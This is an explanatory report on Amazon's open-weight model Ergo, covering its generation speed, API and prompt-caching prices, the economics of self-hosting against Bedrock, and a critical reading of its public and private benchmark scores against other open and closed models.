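Ignoring prefill, a programming task with 100,000 output tokens and 50 five-second tool calls would take 500 seconds at 400 tokens per second, half of it spent generating output and half waiting for tools. At 2,200 tokens per second, generation would take 45 seconds and the whole task 295, so it would finish 1.7 times as fast. Even instant generation would only double the speed. If generation took up 80 per cent of the original time, the faster service would finish the task 2.9 times as fast, and if it took up 20 per cent, only 1.2 times as fast.

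Amazon reports that Ergo spends an average of 14.3 minutes on each coding task in the company's private benchmark. If Amazon measured this at 400 tokens per second and Ergo spent half the time writing, increasing the speed to 2,200 tokens per second would reduce the average to about 8.5 minutes. Customers with slow test suites could gain more by running tests in parallel than by paying for faster output.

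Output speed can still change how people use an agent. A programmer who gets a draft in 45 seconds may wait for it and correct the next step, while one who waits four minutes is more likely to turn to other work. Gillin adds that faster generation can make computation-heavy tasks more economical. For customers, that will depend on the price of Turbo.

### Availability and outside measurements

Turbo was in limited preview at launch, so most customers of Amazon's own service started at 400 tokens per second. Amazon had not announced Turbo's price. DeSantis said more Trainium3SR capacity would follow in the new year.

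Both speeds are Amazon's own figures. Gillin and Millward give the higher one as 2,200 tokens per second, but Dotson writes of "peak speeds of up to 2,200", which implies that typical speeds are lower. He also reports that models of similar capacity generally run at less than half of Ergo's 400 tokens per second on Trainium3. According to Gillin, Amazon says the faster hardware changes neither the model nor the quality of its results. That is credible because the same weights can run on both systems, although different chips may round numbers slightly differently.

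The closest outside evidence is *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026), which tested Trainium3 four days before Ergo's release. It replayed recorded sessions of coding agents against a Trainium3 server and compared the work done per dollar of total hardware and running costs with the results for other chips, at a range of output speeds per user. Across the whole range, Trainium3 did better than every other chip except Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin. This supports the claim that Trainium3 is competitive for this kind of work, but the test didn't measure Ergo or Trainium3SR, and Amazon's chip designers helped the testers understand the hardware and validate the experiments.

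Chen and colleagues also found that Trainium3 can reach its full memory bandwidth when it reads data in small pieces, which they say Nvidia's GPUs can't do. This matters for Ergo because chips normally get less than their advertised bandwidth, and Ergo, as a mixture-of-experts model, scatters its reads over many separate tables.

The tests showed that the time to first token, the delay between sending a request and the start of the answer, could be improved. Tokens per second doesn't include this delay, which an agent incurs at every step. In a task with 50 steps, one extra second before each answer would add 50 seconds, longer than Turbo would need to write 100,000 tokens.

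## What Ergo costs to use or to host

*Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (Fried, 2026) describes the launch as Amazon joining a race to offer businesses far cheaper AI. Bedrock charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. Input that the service has recently processed costs $0.03 per million tokens. These prices are for Bedrock's global service, which may process a request in any of several countries. The United States version costs 10 per cent more, at $1.10, $3.30 and $0.033.

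### Prompt caching

An agent sends its whole history to the model at every step, because the model keeps nothing between requests. The service may receive the instructions and the first file the agent opened dozens of times. Prompt caching makes this affordable. A service with caching keeps the numbers that attention stored during prefill after each answer. If the next request begins with the same text, the service loads those numbers instead of calculating them again, and charges a lower price for that part.

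The match has to be exact and start at the first token. Each token's stored numbers depend on all the tokens before it, so a change near the beginning makes the stored numbers after it unusable. A developer whose program puts the current time at the top of every prompt would pay full price for nearly all the input. If the program put the time at the end, the developer would pay full price only for the new text.

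Suppose a coding agent calls the model 17 times and its context grows evenly to 250,000 tokens. Of these, 200,000 are instructions, files and tool results, and 50,000 are the model's output. Over the task, the agent resends 2 million tokens that the service has already processed. The table shows the cost with Ergo and with Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 5.5, whose prices come from *Amazon Ergo vs. Claude Opus 5.5* (Aleinikov, 2026).

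| | Tokens | Ergo, per million | Ergo, cost | Opus 5.5, per million | Opus 5.5, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 2,000,000 | $0.03 | $0.06 | $0.20 | $0.40 |
| New input | 200,000 | $1.00 | $0.20 | $4.00 | $0.80 |
| Output | 50,000 | $3.00 | $0.15 | $20.00 | $1.00 |
| Total | 2,250,000 | | $0.41 | | $2.20 |

Without caching, all 2.2 million input tokens would be charged at full price, and the task would cost $2.35 with Ergo and $9.80 with Opus 5.5. Caching saves more as the number of calls grows. If the agent reached the same 250,000 tokens in 50 calls instead of 17, it would resend about 6.1 million tokens. The task would then cost $0.53 on Ergo with caching and $6.48 without.

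In the 17-call example, 91 per cent of the input comes from the cache. The share can be higher for real agents. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports a share above 95 per cent for the coding sessions in its test of AI hardware. At 95 per cent, Ergo's input costs about 8 cents per million tokens on average.

Cached numbers take up memory, so services usually delete them after a period without use. If an agent waits overnight for a person's approval, its cache may be deleted. Processing a context of 250,000 tokens again would cost $0.25, while reading it from the cache would cost less than a cent.

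### Ergo's price against closed models

In the press release that TechPowerUp reprints, Amazon calls Ergo's price "a fraction of the cost of models with similar capabilities". Opus 5.5 costs 5.4 times as much in the example. The table above leaves out the separate price for writing Anthropic models' input to the cache, which is listed in AWS's price list, *Amazon Bedrock*, so the gap could be wider in practice. Ergo is also cheaper than Nova Premier 1.0, one of Amazon's closed models, which costs $2.50 for input and $12.50 for output.

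The comparison assumes that both models use the same number of tokens. They probably don't, since they divide text differently and produce different amounts of reasoning before they answer. Opus 5.5 also scored higher than Ergo on most of the tests in Amazon's announcement, so part of the price difference is for a stronger model.

*The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (Ornn Data, 2026) addresses this second problem by matching models on a combined benchmark score. The cheapest open-weight model with a given score generally completed a task for roughly a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed one. At some scores, however, a closed model was cheaper, and no open-weight model in the sample reached the highest scores.

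At $0.41 per attempt against $2.20 for Opus 5.5, Ergo would cost less per successful task even if it succeeded only a fifth as often. But somebody has to notice each failure, and an hour of a programmer's time costs far more than either attempt.

### Amazon's figures for cost and time per task

Amazon reports that Ergo averaged $1.41 and 14.3 minutes per task on the software-engineering part of the company's private benchmark, compared with $1.58 and 21.7 minutes for Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI's open-weight model.

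Amazon describes this as "50% faster", referring to the rate of work. Running tasks one after another, Ergo would finish 4.2 per hour and Kimi 2.8, a difference of about 52 per cent. Each task therefore takes Ergo about a third less time, rather than half. The cost is 11 per cent lower, which Amazon rounds to 10.

Ergo's cost advantage over Kimi is larger when measured per successful task. Ergo passed 65.4 per cent of these tasks on a single attempt and Kimi 58.6 per cent. Dividing each model's average cost by its pass rate gives $2.16 per success for Ergo and $2.70 for Kimi, which makes Ergo 20 per cent cheaper. This assumes that Amazon's averages include the failed attempts.

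Both comparisons reflect the hosting services as well as the models. Anyone can host Kimi, so its speed and cost depend on the company that ran it, the chips that company used and how many other customers it was serving. A faster host would narrow the gap in time, perhaps at a higher price. Ergo's time of 14.3 minutes also depends on where Amazon ran it, and the downloaded model would take longer on a slower server.

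The two figures for Ergo are reasonably consistent. If Amazon applied Bedrock's prices and the mix of tokens was the same as in the 17-call example, $1.41 would pay for about 170,000 output tokens. At 400 tokens per second, Ergo would generate them in about seven minutes, half of the average task time, and would spend the rest reading input and waiting for tools.

### Prices at other hosting companies

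Ergo's listings on *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* grew from three to nine on 3 December 2026. The nine come from seven companies, because Bedrock and InferenceNet have two each. The last column shows what the 17-call example would cost at each company's prices.

| Host, 3 December 2026 | Input | Cached input | Output | Context (tokens) | Example task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferenceNet (both listings) | $0.90 | $0.027 | $2.70 | 1.05 million | $0.37 |
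| Amazon Bedrock, global | $1.00 | $0.03 | $3.00 | 1.05 million | $0.41 |
| Morph | $1.00 | $0.03 | $3.00 | 1.05 million | $0.41 |
| Pareto Inference | $1.00 | $0.03 | $3.00 | 1.05 million | $0.41 |
| Featherless | $1.00 | $0.03 | $3.00 | 262,000 | $0.41 |
| Amazon Bedrock, US | $1.10 | $0.033 | $3.30 | 1.05 million | $0.45 |
| Io Net | $1.00 | $0.08 | $3.00 | 1.05 million | $0.51 |
| Reka | $1.00 | $0.10 | $3.00 | 1.05 million | $0.55 |

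Io Net and Reka charge the same as Bedrock for new input and output, but the example costs 24 per cent more at Io Net and 34 per cent more at Reka because of their cache prices. For an agent, the price of cached input can matter more than a small discount on new input and output. The example's final context of 250,000 tokens nearly reaches Featherless's limit.

Prices for Ergo are unusually close together. The highest output price is 1.2 times the lowest, whereas *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* reports ratios of 1.8 to 5.6 for several widely served open models. Two days after the release, most hosts had probably copied Amazon's price, and the range may widen as they learn what Ergo costs to run.

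The listings did not yet include measurements of speed, Bedrock's main selling point. Reported uptime ranged from 94.9 per cent at Featherless to 100 per cent at Reka. Bedrock's global service was at 97.8 per cent. These figures cover only a couple of days, which is too short a period to judge reliability.

### The hardware needed to run Ergo

A company that runs Ergo itself needs enough memory for the weights, which take up 626 GB in the smallest download, and for the numbers that attention stores during each conversation. Eight of Nvidia's 80 GB H100 chips have 640 GB in total, only 14 GB more than the weights, which is too little for useful work. This is why the official guides start with the H200 and B200.

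| Server | Total memory | Left after loading Ergo |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × H200 | 1.13 TB | 0.5 TB |
| 8 × B200 | 1.5 TB | 0.9 TB |
| 8 × B300 | 2.3 TB | 1.7 TB |

The totals for the two newer servers come from aistack's *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026), a series of hosting tests by the Belgian chip-research institute imec. In the earlier 70-layer illustration, a 100,000-token conversation needs about 9 GB, so the H200 server could hold about 55 such conversations, or five of a million tokens each.

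Ergo is easier to host than some of its rivals. The weights of Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, take up 1.4 TB, and aistack had to use B300 chips because a B200 server would have had no memory left for conversations. aistack estimates that this raised the hardware cost by about 20 per cent.

A company can use vLLM or SGLang, both free, as the serving software. *vLLM vs. SGLang* (Clyburn, 2026) compares the memory technique associated with each. vLLM's PagedAttention divides the stored numbers into small blocks, so the software doesn't have to reserve space for the longest possible conversation. SGLang's RadixAttention arranges the numbers in a tree, so requests with the same beginning can share one copy. This suits a team whose agents all start with the same long instructions.

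Amazon's Hugging Face page gives one command to install vLLM and another to start the model. The server accepts requests in the same form as OpenAI's service, so a company can often switch existing programs to it by changing an address and a model name. Slashdot quotes TechCrunch as questioning how easy running Ergo would be at first, because Amazon optimised it for its own chips. Six outside companies were selling access within two days, so specialists, at least, were able to host it quickly.

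### When self-hosting costs less than Bedrock

A rented server costs the same whether it is busy or idle, while Bedrock charges only for tokens. Self-hosting therefore saves money only above a certain amount of work. Mills (2026), in *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri*, gives a rental price of $3.62 per hour for one H200, as of 8 October. For eight chips:

8 × $3.62 = $28.96 per hour

$28.96 ÷ $0.41 per task ≈ 71 tasks per hour

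Renting the server for a year would cost about $254,000. To match Bedrock's global price, it would have to complete 71 tasks like the example every hour, day and night, which means processing about 3,900 new input tokens and generating about 980 output tokens per second.

Memory sets a rough upper limit on the server's output. Its free 0.5 TB would hold about 45 of these tasks at once, at an average context of 125,000 tokens. Each pass through the model would then read about 0.5 TB of weights and 0.5 TB of data stored for the tasks, and produce 45 tokens, one for each task. Eight H200s can read at most 38 TB per second, which allows about 38 passes, or 1,700 tokens, per second. Drafting several tokens ahead could raise this limit, but the server also loses time to prefill and communication between chips. A server kept busy around the clock could just about match Bedrock's price.

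Few companies use their servers so evenly. According to aistack, demand for coding agents is near zero overnight, rises through the morning, dips at lunch and peaks again in the afternoon. It cites an average utilisation of 15 to 22 per cent for internal developer tools, and says even well-run systems rarely exceed 25 to 35 per cent. A company that rented the server all week but used it for only 40 hours would need to complete 297 tasks per hour of use, or about 4,100 output tokens per second, which is more than twice the estimated limit.

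The available tests also suggest that running Ergo on rented hardware costs more than using it through Bedrock. Gupta reports that the technical site ComputingForGeeks rented an eight-chip H200 server and found that running Ergo on it cost about twice the Bedrock price. In aistack's test of another open-weight model, GLM-5.2, 16 coding agents sharing eight B200 chips produced only about 170 tokens per second in total. Bedrock would charge about $5 per hour for Ergo at that rate, assuming the example's mix of tokens.

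Utilisation affects the cost of running smaller models too. For gpt-oss-120b, which has 5.1 billion active parameters, *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* calculates that a rented H200 produces a million output tokens for $0.35 at full use and $0.98 under more realistic conditions. A large cloud service can keep its chips busier because its many customers have different busy periods. Amazon also runs Ergo on its own Trainium3 chips, which did more work per dollar than most other chips in Chen and colleagues' test.

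A company can get more for its money by also using the server at night, when agents can check code, process documents or investigate bug reports. Teams in several time zones spread the load further. The company can also avoid paying for idle time by renting a server only during working hours, if one is available every morning.

Long contracts can also cut the cost. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* estimates the three-year rental price of an H200 at 51 per cent of the one-month price. A similar discount on Mills's price would lower the break-even point to about 36 tasks per hour, but the company would have to keep paying even if a better chip or a cheaper service appeared.

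Gupta gives a price of $400,000 to $500,000 for buying an eight-chip server. At $450,000, the same money would pay for 1.1 million example tasks on Bedrock, or about 750 per day over four years. The server would therefore have to run 31 tasks per hour to break even, less than half as many as one rented at the hourly price. This comparison excludes electricity, space and staff. The hardware costs only $112,500 per year, so the salary of one engineer to look after it could double the cost.

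aistack concludes that most companies probably shouldn't buy chips to save money. It sees better reasons in data that must stay on the premises and in freedom from an outside provider's usage limits. On a rented server at twice the Bedrock price, a company would pay about 41 cents extra per example task for that control.

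## Results on public benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, scored in a fixed way, that people use to compare models. Amazon's launch announcement gives results on nine public benchmarks for Ergo, seven other open-weight models and five closed ones. Ergo scores about as high as the newest closed models at changing existing software and automating office work, but only about half as high, or lower, on very long programming projects and scientific research.

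In most of these tests, the model works as an agent inside a program called a harness. The harness affects the score, so testers who use different harnesses can get different results for the same model.

### Tests of programming

DeepSWE, a coding benchmark made by the company Datacurve, has 113 tasks in 91 open-source projects and five programming languages. The agent gets a brief description of a change to a project's code and must make that change without human help or internet access. Datacurve says its own solutions to the tasks average 668 lines of code, while older tests such as SWE-Bench Pro use single-file changes that average 120 lines.

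Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results. A model is therefore less likely to have seen the answers in training. A hand-written program grades each task by checking how the finished software behaves, so it can accept a solution built differently from Datacurve's. The agent never sees this program, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE*. Datacurve chose this approach because its audit of older graders found 8 per cent false positives, where a wrong solution passes, and 25 per cent false negatives, where a correct one fails. On the public leaderboard, each model attempts every task four times, and its score is the share of attempts that pass. An agent that runs out of time or context fails the task.

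FrontierSWE v2 has only 34 tasks, but each is a substantial project with a limit of 20 hours. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* gives three examples: rewriting git, the program most developers use to track versions of their code, in the language Zig; decoding speech from magnetic recordings of brain activity; and training a model to forecast the weather. Each attempt gets a score from 0 to 100 per cent, so partial progress counts. The leaderboard reports each model's average score over five attempts per task, all run in the same simple harness at the highest reasoning setting.

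A 20-hour task doesn't fit in a model's context. Writing continuously at 400 tokens per second, Ergo would fill its million-token context in less than 45 minutes. The agent then has to work from summaries of its earlier work or from notes it saved in files.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks that an agent carries out in a terminal, a text window for typing commands to a computer. The tasks come from a set that spans seven domains, and the results may be source code, a database, a chip design, a mathematical proof or a musical score. The agent can use the internet but is told not to look for solutions to the task. When it finishes, its files go to a separate environment for testing, which the Terminal-Bench team says prevents many ways of cheating. Each attempt is scored as a pass or a fail.

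The current version of Terminal-Bench came out in August 2026. Its developers removed eight tasks from the previous version, including two that every current model always solved and two whose solutions had become public. They also fixed 19 others and gave every task an eight-hour limit, which the strongest models rarely reach.

In ProgramBench, the agent writes a new program instead of changing an existing one. The SWE-bench team released it in May 2026 to test whether models can write meaningful software from scratch. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes the starting point as an idea in a prompt. Amazon reports the share of tasks "almost resolved", a looser standard than a complete solution.

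### Tests of science and office work

Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 applies Terminal-Bench's method to 70 tasks from researchers' own work. In one, the agent classifies 40 lakes on the Greenland ice sheet by how they drain, using a season of satellite images and an expert's written instructions. In another, it proves a theorem in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Others involve data from melanoma patients, the cosmic microwave background and a crack in a mechanical part.

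Researchers proposed 920 tasks, and reviewers rejected any that the strongest models already solved easily. The Terminal-Bench team says it calibrated this first release, published in August, against Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the leading models at the time. Opus 5 had the highest score, at only 30 per cent.

FrontierML is in the same part of Amazon's table, "Science and ML". Going by the name, its tasks are machine-learning work.

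The three tests of office work come from Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models. AutomationBench-AA has 657 tasks in which the agent operates online business software by sending requests directly to the programs. A task might be to find overdue invoices in an accounting system, send reminders and record them in a sales database. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the agent earns credit for completing the work but scores zero on any task in which it violates a guardrail, a limit on what it may do. For example, an agent would score zero if it sent every reminder but also emailed a customer it had been told not to contact. The tasks are private, which makes it harder for developers to train models on them.

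AA-Briefcase 1.1 has 91 tasks across four business scenarios, and the agent has to deliver finished files. Artificial Analysis compares models' work in pairs for task success, quality of analysis and presentation, then combines the results into an Elo rating. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64 per cent of their comparisons.

GDPval-AA also consists of professional tasks, which the agent completes with access to the web and a command line. Artificial Analysis published results as Elo ratings in June, whereas Amazon reports a "weighted score" for version 1.0. Artificial Analysis has since moved to version 2.1.

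### Ergo's scores against closed models

The table compares Ergo with five closed models. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Opus 4.8 are Anthropic's, and the GPT models are OpenAI's. A dagger marks a score from an independent leaderboard, and Amazon ran the other tests.

| Benchmark | Ergo | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 74.2 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 71.2 | 69.2 | 60.1 |
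| FrontierSWE v2 | 31.5 | 69.9† | 62.3† | 65.5† | 9.3 | 31.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 46.2 | 65.2† | 65.2† | 58.3 | 13.1 | 20.8 |
| ProgramBench | 23.5 | 63.5† | 68.8 | 54.8 | 10.1 | 21.7 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 21.3 | 70.2 | 61.2 | 67.9 | 6.3 | 9.0 |
| FrontierML | 24.5 | 53.5 | 57.5 | 42.9 | 6.4 | 16.9 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 70.0† | 76.4† | 69.5† | 68.5† | 47.3† | 45.6† |
| GDPval-AA 1.0 | 86.2 | 84.4 | 90.8 | 87.5 | 83.3 | 86.5 |
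| AA-Briefcase 1.1 (Elo) | 1615† | 1783† | 1797† | 1570† | 1135† | 1321† |

Ergo leads Opus 5.5 by 2.9 points on DeepSWE, or about three of 113 tasks, which is too small a lead to show which model is better. *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models* (theanonymousone, 2026) includes a copy of the June leaderboard, with margins of error of 4 to 6 points. The half-point difference on AutomationBench-AA is also negligible. Artificial Analysis runs each of the 657 tasks once, so chance alone could easily change a score near 70 by a point or two.

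The large gaps far exceed such margins. Opus 5.5 scored about twice as high as Ergo on FrontierSWE v2 and nearly three times as high on Terminal-Bench Science and ProgramBench.

### Possible reasons for the pattern

Any explanation of this pattern is conjecture for now, but the other models' scores narrow it down.

DeepSWE doesn't separate recent models well, since strong models now differ by only a few points. An archived Artificial Analysis page shows that GPT-5.5, an older model, led the GDPval-AA ranking in April. It came within about two points of Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE but scored 9.3 to Opus 5.5's 62.3 on FrontierSWE v2. A model can therefore nearly match Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE and still be much weaker at longer work. The best score listed in LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1* is 79.0, so there is still some room for improvement on the benchmark.

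Ergo is probably not particularly weak at science, despite its low score on Terminal-Bench Science. It scored 21.3 there, almost the same as the 21.4 for Fable 5, a closed model from June. The two are also close on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Ergo scored 46.2 and Fable 5 scored 44.5, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, a leaderboard page from a data company that supports the benchmark. Ergo's science score more likely looks low because reviewers chose the tasks to be hard for the models of that summer, and newer closed models have improved a great deal since. Opus 5 scored 30.0 on the science benchmark on its release in July, and Opus 5.5 scored 63.3 two months later, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science*.

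The length of the tasks may also contribute, because small differences in reliability add up over many steps. If one model got through 99.8 per cent of steps without a fatal mistake and another 99.95 per cent, they would complete 84 and 96 per cent of 85-step tasks, but 14 and 61 per cent of 1,000-step tasks. The leading models on the June DeepSWE leaderboard averaged about 85 steps. This calculation is rough, because real agents notice and repair many of their mistakes, but it shows how two models could be close on DeepSWE and far apart on FrontierSWE v2. There is also a large gap between Ergo and the newest closed models on Amazon's private test of very long tasks.

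Ergo's lack of image input could lower its score on FrontierSWE v2, since visual reasoning is one of the benchmark's five areas, but it can't explain most of the gap with Opus 5.5. If a fifth of the tasks needed vision and Ergo scored zero on all of them, it would average 39.4 on the rest, well below Opus 5.5's overall 62.3.

Ergo's result on AutomationBench-AA is more favourable than its result on DeepSWE, because AutomationBench-AA separates older models from newer ones. Ergo scored over 20 points higher than GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and about the same as Opus 5.5. Amazon designed Ergo for business workflows, so it may have trained the model heavily on this kind of task. Other developers of open-weight models may have done the same. For example, Mistral Large 4 scored 57.8, also well above GPT-5.5, but it is far behind GPT-5.5 on DeepSWE.

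### Which tests Amazon ran itself

The public part of Amazon's table contains 117 scores for 13 models. Amazon took 37 from independent leaderboards and produced the other 80 itself, including seven of Ergo's nine. Ergo's other two scores, on AutomationBench-AA and AA-Briefcase, come from an independent tester.

Companies commonly run their own tests for a launch because leaderboards often haven't tested the new model yet. But a company can choose the harness, reasoning setting and time limit, and it knows what suits its own model better than what suits its competitors' models. One check is to compare Amazon's scores for other companies' models with those on Snorkel AI's leaderboards.

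| Model | Benchmark | Amazon's run | Snorkel AI's leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 58.3 | 58.2 ± 2.8 |
| GLM 5.3 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 36.9 | 41.8 ± 3.2 |
| Opus 4.8 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 20.8 | 23.6 ± 3.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Terminal-Bench Science | 67.9 | 68.1 ± 3.2 |
| Opus 5.5 | Terminal-Bench Science | 61.2 | 63.3 ± 3.3 |
| Opus 4.8 | Terminal-Bench Science | 9.0 | 10.5 ± 2.1 |

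Amazon's results are lower in five of the six cases, but only the one for GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, is outside the leaderboard's margin. Amazon's DeepSWE score of 69.2 for GPT-5.5 is also close to the public score of 67 in June. Amazon's testing of competitors therefore looks broadly fair. The comparison is weaker evidence about Ergo's own scores, which Amazon could have raised by choosing settings that suit its model.

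Mixing Amazon's scores with scores from other testers matters most when models are close. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Ergo leads GLM 5.3 by 9.3 points if both scores come from Amazon, but by 4.4 if GLM's score comes from Snorkel AI. On FrontierSWE v2, Amazon compares its own result for Ergo, 31.5, with a leaderboard result for GLM 5.3, 30.2. That difference could come entirely from how each tester ran the benchmark.

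Amazon's set-up could also give slightly lower scores in general, in which case Ergo would do better on the leaderboards than in Amazon's table. Either way, a difference of a few points couldn't close the gap of about 31 points between Ergo and Opus 5.5 on FrontierSWE v2.

Scores from independent leaderboards can also differ. Amazon's table gives GLM 5.3 a leaderboard score of 5.7 on Terminal-Bench Science, whereas Snorkel AI lists 8.1. The test has 70 tasks with three attempts at each, so the difference is five successful attempts.

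### Amazon's ranking claims

Amazon says Ergo ranks first among American open-weight models on all seven coding benchmarks it reports, and first or second among all the open-weight models in the comparison. Both claims match its table. But three of the seven benchmarks are parts of FMR-Bench, which is private to Amazon, so outsiders can check the claims on only four: DeepSWE, FrontierSWE v2, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and ProgramBench.

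Ergo's closest American competitor on all four benchmarks is Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines Lab. Ergo leads it by 5.6 points on FrontierSWE v2, 6.9 on DeepSWE, 11.3 on ProgramBench and 33.3 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The last two gaps are much too large to come from differences in testing. Ergo also places first among American open-weight models in an outside ranking on agent tasks, though it is only four points ahead of Inkling 2 Small and 32nd overall, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026).

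Amazon's claim to first place among all open-weight models on FrontierSWE v2 is weaker. Ergo's lead of 1.3 points over GLM 5.3 is less than half of one task out of 34 and depends on the mixed sources. Ergo and GLM 5.3 are best regarded as tied on this test.

Ergo also leads the American models on four of the five public benchmarks outside coding. The exception is GDPval-AA, where it ranks sixth of the eight open-weight models, behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, Inkling 2 Small, GLM 5.3, Mistral Large 4 and Meta's Muse Spark Open. Of the two American models ahead of it, Inkling 2 Small leads by 2.2 points and Muse Spark Open by only 0.1.

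This result probably shouldn't count much against Ergo. On GDPval-AA, Fable 5.2 scores lower than Ergo and all five of those models, but it is among the strongest on nearly every other test in the table. Version 1.0, at least as Amazon scored it, seems to be a poor measure of differences between current models.

The three charts at the top of Amazon's announcement rank Ergo one place higher than the full table does, because they omit Fable 5.2, which scored higher on all three tests. The charts put Ergo second on DeepSWE and AutomationBench-AA, behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, and fourth on Terminal-Bench Science. Among all the models Amazon compared, Ergo is third on the first two tests and fifth on the last. Amazon says the ranks apply to "the models shown" and gives Fable 5.2's scores further down the same page, so its claim is accurate as worded. But a reader who looks only at the charts would think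 Ergo had beaten every closed model on DeepSWE and AutomationBench-AA.

### Whether Ergo is close to the latest closed models

Peter DeSantis said in his keynote that Ergo was "not quite as good" as the latest closed models but "close", as Millward reports. This is a fair description of the results on DeepSWE and AutomationBench-AA, where Ergo scored slightly higher than both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. It is also reasonable for GDPval-AA, though that test may not be very informative. On AA-Briefcase, Ergo is 45 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra but 182 behind Opus 5.5, whose work should therefore win about 74 per cent of comparisons with Ergo's.

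On the other five benchmarks, Ergo trails all three of the newest closed models in Amazon's table. Its score is 71 per cent of the best score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 45 per cent on FrontierSWE v2, 43 per cent on FrontierML, 34 per cent on ProgramBench and 30 per cent on Terminal-Bench Science. These benchmarks include the longest tasks, which are supposed to be Ergo's speciality.

Amazon's comparison omits some important closed models, including Google's Gemini 4. It uses GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, rather than the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. On SWE-bench CLI, another coding test, Snorkel AI lists a version called Gemini 4 Argon 0.3 points behind Opus 5.5. Adding the missing models might widen the gap between Ergo and the best closed model, but couldn't narrow it on any test.

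GPT-6.1 Sol, a closed model, would be an especially useful comparison for customers who want to save money. It scored 58.2 per cent on Snorkel AI's Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard, 12 points more than Ergo scored in Amazon's run. Its full evaluation cost about $600, compared with $3,300 for GPT-6 Astra, which had the same score.

DeSantis also said Ergo was "ahead of the best models from just a few months ago". Amazon's table supports this by comparing Ergo with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, which Amazon calls the previous generation. Ergo beats GPT-5.5 on all nine public benchmarks and Opus 4.8 on eight, though by only 0.3 points on FrontierSWE v2. But Opus 4.8 was six months old when Amazon released Ergo, and Anthropic had released stronger models over the summer, several of which are on Snorkel AI's leaderboards.

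| Model | Release date | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Terminal-Bench Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 23.6 | 10.5 |
| Fable 5 | 9 June | 44.5 | 21.4 |
| Opus 5 | 24 July | 53.9 | 30.0 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 57.9 | 40.0 |
| Ergo (Amazon's runs) | 1 December | 46.2 | 21.3 |

On these two tests, Ergo is about level with Fable 5, which came out nearly six months earlier, and clearly behind Opus 5, which came out four months earlier. DeSantis's statement is true for these tests only if "a few months" means about six. It holds more easily on DeepSWE and AutomationBench-AA, where Ergo scores level with closed models released in September.

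## Amazon's private benchmark and tests by outsiders

Amazon also tested Ergo on FMR-Bench, a private benchmark whose tasks come from Amazon's businesses, from retail to chip design. Amazon believes these tasks are "the most objective measure" of how Ergo will perform for customers. Ergo scores higher than every other open-weight model on all three parts of the benchmark, but well below the newest closed models.

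### The three parts of FMR-Bench

AI SWE consists of software-engineering tasks, and Ultra Long Horizon consists of much longer ones. Both use pass@1, the share of tasks a model solves on a single attempt.

Code Quality uses a rubric, a list of criteria that each earn points. It makes sense to grade quality separately because code can work but be hard to maintain. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave coding agents 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote code that worked but that the projects couldn't easily use, because it lacked tests, was poorly formatted or was generally low in quality. *Beyond Binary Correctness* (Chandwani and Gupta, 2026) describes a rubric-based test in which experts set the criteria and AI judges apply them to long business tasks. Amazon may grade differently, but Ergo's 32.1 is still a share of the available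 points and doesn't mean that 32 per cent of its programs were good enough to use.

Amazon ran all the tests itself.

| Model | AI SWE | Ultra Long Horizon | Code Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Open-weight** | | | |
| Ergo | 65.4 | 20.5 | 32.1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 58.6 | 13.1 | 28.1 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 51.3 | 6.0 | 26.6 |
| GLM 5.3 | 44.3 | 9.7 | 19.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 39.4 | 7.5 | 20.4 |
| Muse Spark Open | 28.1 | 1.2 | 8.3 |
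| Beam | 26.4 | 0.8 | 5.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 4.1 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| **Closed** | | | |
| Opus 5.5 | 85.3 | 60.1 | 49.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.8 | 44.9 | 45.2 |
| Fable 5.2 | 78.7 | 72.6 | 51.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.3 | 7.3 | 22.4 |
| Opus 4.8 | 40.8 | 5.7 | 16.7 |

Amazon describes Ergo as "in the mix with the frontier" in its heading for the AI SWE results. That is generous, since Ergo fails 34.6 per cent of the tasks and Opus 5.5 only 14.7 per cent. Ergo's main advantage over Opus 5.5 on this test is its price. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), AWS says Ergo finished the tasks about 3.5 times as fast and at a tenth of the cost. After adjusting for pass rates, Opus 5.5 costs about 7.7 times as much as Ergo per solved task, not counting the cost of checking the work.

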